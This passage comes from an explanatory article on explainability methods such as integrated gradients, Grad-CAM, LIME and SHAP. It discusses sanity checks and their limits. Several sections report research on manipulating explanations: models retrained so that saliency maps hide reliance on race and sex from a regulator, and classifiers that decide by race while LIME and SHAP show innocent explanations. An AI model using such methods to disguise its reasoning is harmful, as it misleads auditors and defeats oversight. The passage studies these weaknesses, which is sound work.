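The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times input give x a score of zero, even though the output depends only on x. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1.

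That score equals f(2) − f(0), as the fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees. By the same theorem, the scores of all the inputs always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and if the scores don't add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′), the user needs more points.

The result depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and for which the model's score is near zero, such as a black image, or for text a vector of zeros in place of each word's vector. With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so the black ball's pixels still get zero attribution.

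Completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among the inputs. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) outputs 1 for the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley value, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective. They argued for their method from axioms, such as the requirement that two networks with identical outputs get identical attributions. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the claims that these axioms single out integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved uniqueness using different sets of axioms. I don't think this settles much for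 a user, who still has to decide whether those are the right axioms.

Ancona and colleagues showed why a single score per pixel can't fully capture how pixels affect the output. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and deleted pixels from an image of a zero, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The pixels chosen by occlusion, which blanks one pixel at a time, had more effect on the output at first, but after about 20 deletions those chosen by integrated gradients had more. Occlusion was better at measuring the effect of individual pixels, while integrated gradients better captured their joint effect. They also proved that none of the methods they compared, including gradient times input, can correctly predict the effect of deleting every set of pixels unless the network behaves linearly.

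The method has still helped people find mistakes. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this to an architectural flaw that made the network treat those atoms identically. In a model that classified questions, they found that the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question. Bau thinks integrated gradients is probably the most widely used gradient-based method.

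### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the speckle came from meaningless local variation. They followed one pixel's gradient while changing a photograph so little that people couldn't see the difference, and it fluctuated sharply, even though the network classified every version correctly. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the photograph n times and averages the maps:

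M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise)

This is close to what Baehrens and colleagues had suggested for outliers. Noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference.

The evidence that SmoothGrad improves the maps was entirely visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged that the highlights fell more consistently on the object than with the plain gradient or integrated gradients. They acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does, in which case smoothing removes real information. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that SmoothGrad can also introduce noise, because its random changes push some pixels outside the valid range, for instance below black. It estimates that this affects almost every SmoothGrad map.

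### Grad-CAM

Maps made from pixel gradients also tend to look much the same whichever class one asks about. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that guided backpropagation gave nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph containing both. Their solution was to stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where feature maps respond to things like parts of objects and still record roughly where they are. For class c with score y_c, and feature map A_k,

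α_k = the average of ∂y_c/∂A_k(i, j) over all positions (i, j)
L(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

Suppose one feature map responds to dog faces and another to cat faces, and their weights α for the class "dog" are 0.5 and −0.3. Where the dog-face map has an activation of 4 and the cat-face map has 0, L is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Where the activations are reversed, the weighted sum is −0.3 × 4 = −1.2, so L is set to 0. The values of L form a coarse grid, 14 × 14 in the network they mainly used, which they enlarged to the size of the photograph.

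Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. The earlier method reads the weights α directly from the network's output layer, but only works if the network averages each feature map just before that layer. Most networks needed rebuilding and retraining, usually at a small cost in accuracy. Grad-CAM works on the network as it is. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the methods on the validation images of the localisation task, using the same family of network:

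| Method | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 51.46% |
| Grad-CAM | 46.41% |
| Class activation mapping, on a modified network | 45.14% |

The Grad-CAM paper also reports a test in which 43 crowdworkers looked at maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and said which kind each map depicted. They were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation maps, no better than guessing, and 61% of the time when those maps were multiplied by the Grad-CAM map.

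Neither result shows that the maps reflect what the network relied on. To test this, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps and found a rank correlation of 0.254, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful, but 0.254 is still a weak correlation. Bau notes that averaging the gradients works well in practice but has no simple theoretical justification.

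The Grad-CAM paper's most practical example was a classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses. The maps suggested that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and it misclassified several female doctors and male nurses. This prompted the researchers to check the training photographs, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Counting the photographs would have revealed this imbalance without the maps. The researchers added more female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of photographs the same, and accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

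## Did randomization and manipulation tests discredit saliency maps?

By 2018, researchers had many methods for drawing saliency maps and mostly judged them by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a null-model test instead. If a method explains what a network has learned, its maps should change when that learning is destroyed. The results were mixed, although people often cite the paper as proof that saliency maps don't work. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and the result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how one compared the maps.

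### Randomising the weights and the labels

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and redrew the maps. In cascading randomization, they started at the output layer and worked down until the whole network was random, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a photograph classifier. In independent randomization, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to show which layers a map depended on. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

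They compared the maps before and after with four measures:

- The rank correlation between the two sets of pixel scores, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and near 0 if they are unrelated.
- The same correlation after dropping the plus and minus signs.
- Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch.
- The correlation between summaries of the edges in each part of the two maps.

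To calibrate these measures, they compared real gradient maps with random noise, and all four came out close to zero.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomised. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, nor did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. For one network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with completely random weights. Grad-CAM's result was not entirely clear-cut, because it scored about as high on structural similarity as the two methods that failed.

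Integrated gradients and gradient times input still produced maps with a recognisable bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The rank correlation between the original and randomised maps also stayed high if the scores' signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In an image of a white digit on a black background, for example, black pixels stored as 0 still score 0, while the digit's pixels get random positive and negative scores. A map that shows only the size of each score will therefore still show a digit.

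Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that the signs of the attributions carry meaning and that integrated gradients passes the randomization test when the maps keep them. Both sides are right about their own comparison. How people display the map matters in practice, because someone who drops the signs could mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

The label test shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. A large network can memorise such labels, and Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to over 95% accuracy on the shuffled data, though it did no better than guessing on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially compared with those from a network trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient times input again kept the digit's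 shape, but many of their values changed sign.

The paper also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output looked strikingly like the maps from guided backpropagation. A bird's outline is already present in the photograph, but viewers who see it in a map may well conclude that the network used it to recognise the bird.

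Even the plain gradient can highlight edges without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network with one random 3 × 3 filter, a rectifier, and a final step that sums the outputs. A pixel's gradient in this network depends only on which nearby units are switched on. In a uniform area that pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map.

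Later papers have not always reported these results correctly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) lists the plain gradient among the methods that failed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) more accurately says that only two of the tested methods fully passed. Adebayo and colleagues hoped their paper would be a stepping stone to better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods."

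### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

A mathematical explanation for the failure of guided backpropagation had appeared a few months earlier. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a small network with random weights: one convolutional layer with many filters, a rectifier, and an output layer that computes the class scores. Guided backpropagation's map for class k is made of patches, and up to a scaling factor the patch at position j is

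Σ_i max(0, V_ijk) · w_i · [w_i · y_j > 0]

Here y_j is the image patch at position j, w_i is the list of weights in filter i, and V_ijk is the weight connecting that filter's unit at position j to class k. The square bracket equals 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 if it doesn't. The method adds up the patches to get the full map.

Suppose a patch has two pixels, with values (1, 0). The random filters that respond to it are those whose first weight is positive. Their second weight is as often negative as positive, so the average of these filters is proportional to (1, 0), the patch itself. The same happens at every position, so the map approximately reproduces the image.

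This works only because guided backpropagation discards negative signals. The factor max(0, V_ijk) is never negative, so the filters add up instead of cancelling. Its average is also the same for every class, so the map doesn't depend on the class chosen. In the plain gradient, V_ijk keeps its sign, so the contributions cancel and a random network gives noise. The deconvolutional network method also gives noise here, but it begins to reproduce the image once the network being explained has a pooling layer, because pooling mostly selects units that respond to the patch.

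Nie and colleagues confirmed these predictions on random networks, including a random version of VGG-16, a much deeper image classifier. They also tested a trained VGG-16 with a photograph of a panda, altered imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same even though the classification had changed.

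Training does affect guided backpropagation, though. The map for a VGG-16 with random weights reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, while the map for the trained one left out much of the background. Nie and colleagues traced this to the convolutional layers, which learn to ignore some kinds of patch. Randomising only the layers after them made almost no difference to the map. So the map contains some information about what the early layers respond to, but very little about why the network chose one class over another.

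### Changing the map without changing the prediction

Other researchers looked for ways to change a map while leaving the prediction alone. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, did it by changing how the pixels were stored. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits stored as −1 to 0, by adjusting the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift:

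b₂ = b₁ − w · m

where m is the shift, here −1 for every pixel, w is a unit's list of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are its constants in the two networks. The two networks give identical outputs for corresponding images, and their gradients are identical too. But gradient times input gives different maps. A pixel with a value of 0.8 and a gradient of 2 scores 1.6 in the first network. In the second, its value is −0.2 and it scores −0.4.

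Integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks when the baseline was a black image, but not when it was a vector of zeros, because zero represents black in one network and white in the other. Kindermans and colleagues then used a faint drawing of a cat as the shift, and with either baseline, integrated gradients showed a cat in the explanation of a digit. However, the black baseline no longer corresponded to the original one, and shifting the baseline by the same drawing restores the original scores. The experiment is therefore a better reason to choose baselines carefully than to reject the method.

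Guided backpropagation passed this test, so a method can do well on one check and badly on another:

| Method | Random weights (Adebayo and colleagues) | Constant shift of the input (Kindermans and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes, as it should | Map stays the same, as it should |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes, as it should | Not tested |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map stays the same, as it should |
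| Guided Grad-CAM | Map hardly changes | Not tested |
| Gradient times input | Look stays, signs change | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients | Look stays, signs change | Depends on the baseline |

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and altered the photographs. For 512 photographs that the network had classified correctly, they searched for tiny changes that would move the saliency map's highlights without changing the label. In one case, they moved the highlights from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. The attack worked on all three of the main methods, though integrated gradients was the hardest to attack.

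Even random noise of the same size left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the map changed much less, so the noise is mainly a problem for people who rely on individual pixels.

Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the methods were broken. A gradient map is supposed to measure how sensitive the network is at one particular input. Both maps did this correctly, and they differed because the network's sensitivity had changed between the two photographs. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it won't reassure a doctor who wants to know why a scan looks malignant and gets a different answer for a practically identical scan.

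Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the map in advance. They adjusted a photograph x to minimise

‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where x′ is the altered photograph, h(x′) its map, h* the map they wanted, g the network's output, and γ the importance of keeping that output the same. A photograph of a dog could then have the map of a photograph of a cat. In another example, the map was a line of text announcing that the explanation had been manipulated. The attack worked on all six methods they tried, including guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, and every photograph kept its classification.

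They explained this with geometry. All the images that get the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. In a network with rectifiers, this surface consists of flat pieces joined at sharp folds. Crossing a fold turns the gradient abruptly, even though the score hasn't changed. To limit the folding, they replaced the rectifier with a smooth curve called softplus,

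softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

which looks almost like a rectifier when β is large and bends more gently when β is small. For the gradient scaled to length 1, they proved that

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

where d is the distance between two images p and p₀ along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. A smaller β therefore limits how much the map can change.

Their remedy was to use softplus, with β around 1, only for computing the map, leaving the network's predictions unchanged. This recovered the original maps from manipulated photographs, and the smoothed maps were also much harder to attack directly. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but typically needed 10 to 50 runs instead of one. The drawback is that the map describes a smoothed version of the network, which may differ from the real one in important ways.

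An attacker who controls the network can change its saliency maps without altering the photographs. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained image classifiers with an extra loss term that favored misleading maps. For some of the altered networks, the maps always highlighted the border of the picture. For others, the maps for "elephant" and "fire truck" were swapped in images containing both. The manipulation also worked on photographs outside the training set, and top-1 accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. The methods fooled included Grad-CAM, which had passed the randomization tests, and networks altered to fool one method often fooled others.

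Heo and colleagues were worried that a developer could hide a model's bias from a regulator. They trained a model to predict income, and its map gave high importance to race and sex. After they manipulated the model, the map no longer did, and accuracy was essentially unchanged. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the model still relied on race and sex, since it may have learned to use other information correlated with them. But a regulator couldn't tell from the map whether the model still relied on them. Researchers have mounted similar attacks on LIME and SHAP.

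### Objections to the randomization tests

The randomization tests also have problems. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could have caused some of the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network's map should highlight it, and a random network's map might reasonably do the same. If the two maps look alike, the reason may be the pictures rather than the method.

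So they designed tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image combined two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. The guided backpropagation map highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for a network trained on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed a test using digits with an added rectangle or circle, where one network had to name the digit and another had to name the shape.

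These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the model. They don't conflict with the analysis by Nie and colleagues, who had also found that trained convolutional layers filter out parts of the picture. If a network's task never depends on the baboon, the network can learn to filter it out early. But these experiments don't show that guided backpropagation can explain why a network that recognises both objects output "espresso" rather than "baboon".

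Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised the test's measurements in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The test rewards maps that change a lot, which favours noisy ones. They proved that a map of pure noise gets close to the best possible score on structural similarity, although it explains nothing. Gradients in deep networks with rectifiers look rather like noise, which may explain part of the plain gradient's good score.

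They also pointed out that randomising a network from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may hardly affect the output, and the map should then hardly change.

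Binder and colleagues got a very different ranking when they replaced the highest-scoring regions of photographs with blurred copies. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation and by several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation lowered the networks' scores substantially more than blurring those chosen by the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Binder helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation, which did well in this test, but the mathematical point about noise doesn't depend on this result. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test is imperfect too, because it gives the network unnatural images.

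The objection about lower layers is much weaker once every layer is random, because no trained features are left to preserve, yet guided backpropagation still outlined the same bones. Binder and colleagues accept that randomising a model should affect its explanations, but they recommend using the test only to check for any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

Padmanabhan and colleagues repeated the randomization tests on three object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object they find. They concluded that the result depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. Guided backpropagation did as well as integrated gradients on EfficientDet-D0, but much worse on an older detector, Faster R-CNN. However, guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in its rule for rectifiers, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so its success there is no evidence for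 that rule.

### Do the maps help people find mistakes?

A map might be useful without passing every test of faithfulness, so other researchers tested particular uses. One way to check whether a map has found the important pixels is to delete them and see whether the network still answers correctly. But Wang and colleagues note that deletion also damages the image, so it is hard to tell whether the network failed because it lost the important pixels or because the picture looked strange.

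Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the pixels each saliency method scored highest from all the training and test images, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did clearly better.

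Retraining creates its own problem, because the new network can learn to use information that the old one ignored. Suppose a bird's beak and its feet each identify the species, and the original network relied on the beak. If the beak is removed from the images, the retrained network might rely on the feet instead, and accuracy would stay high even though the map had correctly marked the beak. The experiment is good evidence that the maps don't find all the useful information in an image, but weaker evidence about what the original network relied on.

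In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested one of the main practical reasons for using saliency maps, which is to find spurious correlations a network has learned. They trained networks on images with a deliberate flaw, such as a tag or a blurred background that went with one class, and checked whether explanations exposed it. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't already know what to look for, especially if the flaw was hard to see, like the blur. Some maps also highlighted a flaw that the network wasn't using. This limits what one can conclude from the doctor and nurse example in the Grad-CAM paper. Hair and faces are easy to see on a map, and most people would immediately suspect bias, but many real flaws are harder to see or suspect.

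In medicine, people also use saliency maps to show where a disease is. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with regions drawn by radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven were significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists at locating abnormalities, particularly small or complicated ones. A poor location doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, because the model may have used another part of the image, but a doctor shouldn't treat the highlighted area as the location of the disease.

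### Where saliency maps stand in 2026

These tests showed that a sharp, sensible-looking saliency map is not good evidence of what a network has learned. They also make guided backpropagation a poor choice for explaining why a network preferred one class to another. An audit cannot rely on saliency maps alone if the developer has a reason to cheat.

The plain gradient still measures the effect of a very small change at one input. Grad-CAM still gives a rough idea of which region supports a class, and a map can still suggest an error that someone then confirms by changing the image or the training data. Barez and colleagues still endorsed roughly these uses in 2026. Researchers also use gradients in language models for attribution patching, which estimates the effect of swapping an activation without running every swap.

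The randomization test has also spread to other tools, including probes, causal alignments and sparse autoencoders.

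## What do LIME and SHAP compute, and why are they still in use?

LIME and the general form of SHAP work on almost any model because they only require running it on chosen inputs. Saliency maps require a network's gradients, but many models that score loan applicants or patients aren't neural networks, and outside auditors often can't see a model's weights.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining one prediction at a time by imitating the model near that input with a much simpler one. For a text classifier, LIME works like this:

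1. Make several thousand copies of the text, each with some random words deleted.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
3. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model g that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present, using only a handful of words.

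The fit minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f is the original model and z′ is a list of ones and zeros for the words kept and deleted. The weights in g are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged LIME's limits. A list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", and a linear fit will be wrong if the model's output curves sharply even close to the input. They also tested LIME on decision trees and logistic regressions that relied on at most ten known words per text. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average, which is good evidence of faithfulness, though only for simple models.

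The most useful example in the LIME paper was a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the original test set (88.6%) but higher on religious web pages from elsewhere (69.0%, against 57.3% for the original). Most crowdworkers who saw the explanations picked the classifier that did better on the web pages.

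The best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labeled one husky in snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the LIME explanations.

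| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no control group that only looked at the photographs twice, and the two mistakes were already a clue to the answer. Snow is also easy to suspect, so the later tests by Adebayo and colleagues, which included less visible flaws, are probably a better guide to ordinary debugging.

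### SHAP

LIME's distance measure and its σ are guesses, and different guesses give different explanations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted a principled choice and took it from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had proposed a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Let the players join one at a time, record how much the payoff rises as each one joins, and average over every possible order. With M features as the players,

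φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of features that leave out feature i, and v(S) is the payoff when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For a given prediction, v of all the features is the model's output. It's less clear what v should be when some features are absent, because most models can't run if a value such as income is left blank. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's expected output given only the values of the features in S. The scores then add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

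They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three properties: the scores must add up correctly, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes v is already fixed, and that different choices of v give different scores. The theorem therefore doesn't show that SHAP gives the right answer, although people often cite it as proof.

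### A loan application by hand

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants out of 100. It gives 40 points for a high income, 36 for no missed payments, and another 24 for both. The applicant's postcode is also an input but doesn't affect the score. Half of applicants have a high income and half have no missed payments, independently of each other, so the average score is 20 + 18 + 6 = 44.

One applicant has a low income, missed payments and a poor postcode, and scores 0. SHAP divides the 44-point shortfall among the three features.

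- If income comes first, the expected score drops from 44 to 18, because only the points for payments are still possible. Missed payments then take it from 18 to 0.
- If missed payments come first, the expected score drops from 44 to 20. Income then takes it from 20 to 0.

Income therefore gets the average of −26 and −20, which is −23. Missed payments get the average of −18 and −24, which is −21. Postcode gets 0 because it never changes the output.

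Now suppose that everyone with a high income lives in a good postcode and everyone with a low income lives in a poor one. The model is the same, but learning the postcode now reveals the income. Whichever of the two comes first gets the credit, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over all six orders, income gets −12, postcode −12 and missed payments −20. Missed payments are now the main reason, and postcode has a substantial score even though the model ignores it.

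This result follows from Lundberg and Lee's definition, but their usual shortcut avoids it by treating the features as independent. The program fills in an absent feature with values from other people, whether or not those values fit the rest of the application, so postcode gets 0 again.

The other people are the background data, and the attributions depend on who they are. Suppose the pass mark is 40 and the bank compares the applicant only with people who just passed. They all missed payments, as the applicant did, and differ only in having a high income, so income gets the whole −40.

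| Comparison | Income | Missed payments | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, features treated as independent | −23 | −21 | 0 |
| All applicants, postcode matching income | −12 | −20 | −12 |
| Applicants who just passed, features treated as independent | −40 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows are correct Shapley values for the same model and the same person.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

With 30 features there are over a billion subsets, so exact calculation is usually impossible. KernelSHAP samples subsets and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does, but with the weight

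π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

for a sample with k of the M features present, where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose them. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and no penalty on the number of features, the fit returns Shapley values. With ten features, a sample that keeps one feature gets 70 times the weight of a sample that keeps five. LIME would give little weight to a sample with nearly everything removed, whereas KernelSHAP needs such samples to find out what each feature does alone.

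TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, is for models made of many decision trees. It avoids sampling by using the record of how many training examples reached each leaf of each tree. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) explains that this method doesn't assume features are independent, but also can't give credit to a feature that never appears in the trees. A later version of TreeSHAP fills in absent features from background data. Two programs called SHAP can therefore give different explanations of the same prediction even if neither makes a numerical error.

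### What the scores leave out

The most mundane problem is that LIME draws its copies at random, so a second run can give a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users shouldn't overlook this uncertainty. More samples help, and Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than earlier ways of estimating Shapley values. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate.

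Deliberate deception is a more serious problem. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that decided real cases purely by race or gender, yet both tools gave innocent-looking explanations for them. LIME was easier to mislead than SHAP. Auditors therefore face the same problem with these tools as with manipulated saliency maps.

Kumar and colleagues argue that honest users also have problems. If they treat features as independent, they run the model on impossible people, unlike any it learned from. If they account for correlations, they have to model how all the features relate and then decide which ones count as players. In the loan example, removing postcode from the list of players changes income's score from −12 back to −23, although no prediction changes. Some defenders propose using causal knowledge, for instance by crediting a cause before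 its effects, but many users don't have that knowledge.

They also show that the scores can be a bad guide to action. Consider a model with one input,

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x gets a score of +2. That person might reasonably conclude that a higher x would be even better, but 2 is the maximum and any change would lower it.

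Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have pressed a different objection, based on logic. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found classifiers for which exact Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. They also found that the SHAP program's ranking almost never matched the exact one. A small example appears in Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*:

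| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, feature 1 alone determines the output, because the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. The average becomes 1 if we know feature 1, 1.25 if we know feature 2, and 1 if we know both. Feature 1 therefore gets ½(0.25 − 0.25) = 0 and feature 2 gets ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25, so SHAP gives all the credit to feature 2, even though it made no difference to the output.

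The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the question being asked. Learning that feature 2 is 1 does raise the expected output, because feature 2 might have mattered if feature 1 had been 0. SHAP measures that change in expectation, while a rejected applicant probably wants to know what settled the decision. The critics have moved toward this view. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", but Marques-Silva and colleagues now blame the choice of v and propose a replacement that keeps Shapley's rule.

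### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what someone can infer from a feature's score about the model's behaviour near an input. Their theorem covers any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, but LIME does not.

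For example, with one feature x and a baseline of 0, completeness forces the score at x = 1 to be f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does in between. A model whose output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 gets a score of 1. So does a model whose output climbs from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then drops to 1 at x = 1 and is still falling there. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether a slightly higher x would raise or lower the output.

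Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for any two local behaviours one might want to tell apart, provided the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are. For any test based on the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the worst-case error rates are no better than those of a coin flip.

A worst case could be rare in practice, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked whether the scores revealed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

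This is strong evidence against a common use of SHAP. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured benefit to patients. The theorem isn't evidence against using SHAP to explain how a prediction differs from the average, which is what the formula computes. It also doesn't apply to linear models, where a feature's score is its weight times its distance from the mean. Dividing the score by that distance gives the weight, and the weight's sign shows whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the prediction. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a fairly smooth model depends on ten watermark pixels, catching over 90% of real cases with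 no false alarms.

### Why people kept using them

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, for example about the top features or the direction of an effect. In a separate survey, the researchers asked 24 data scientists how they resolved such disagreements. In 86% of responses, the participant either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

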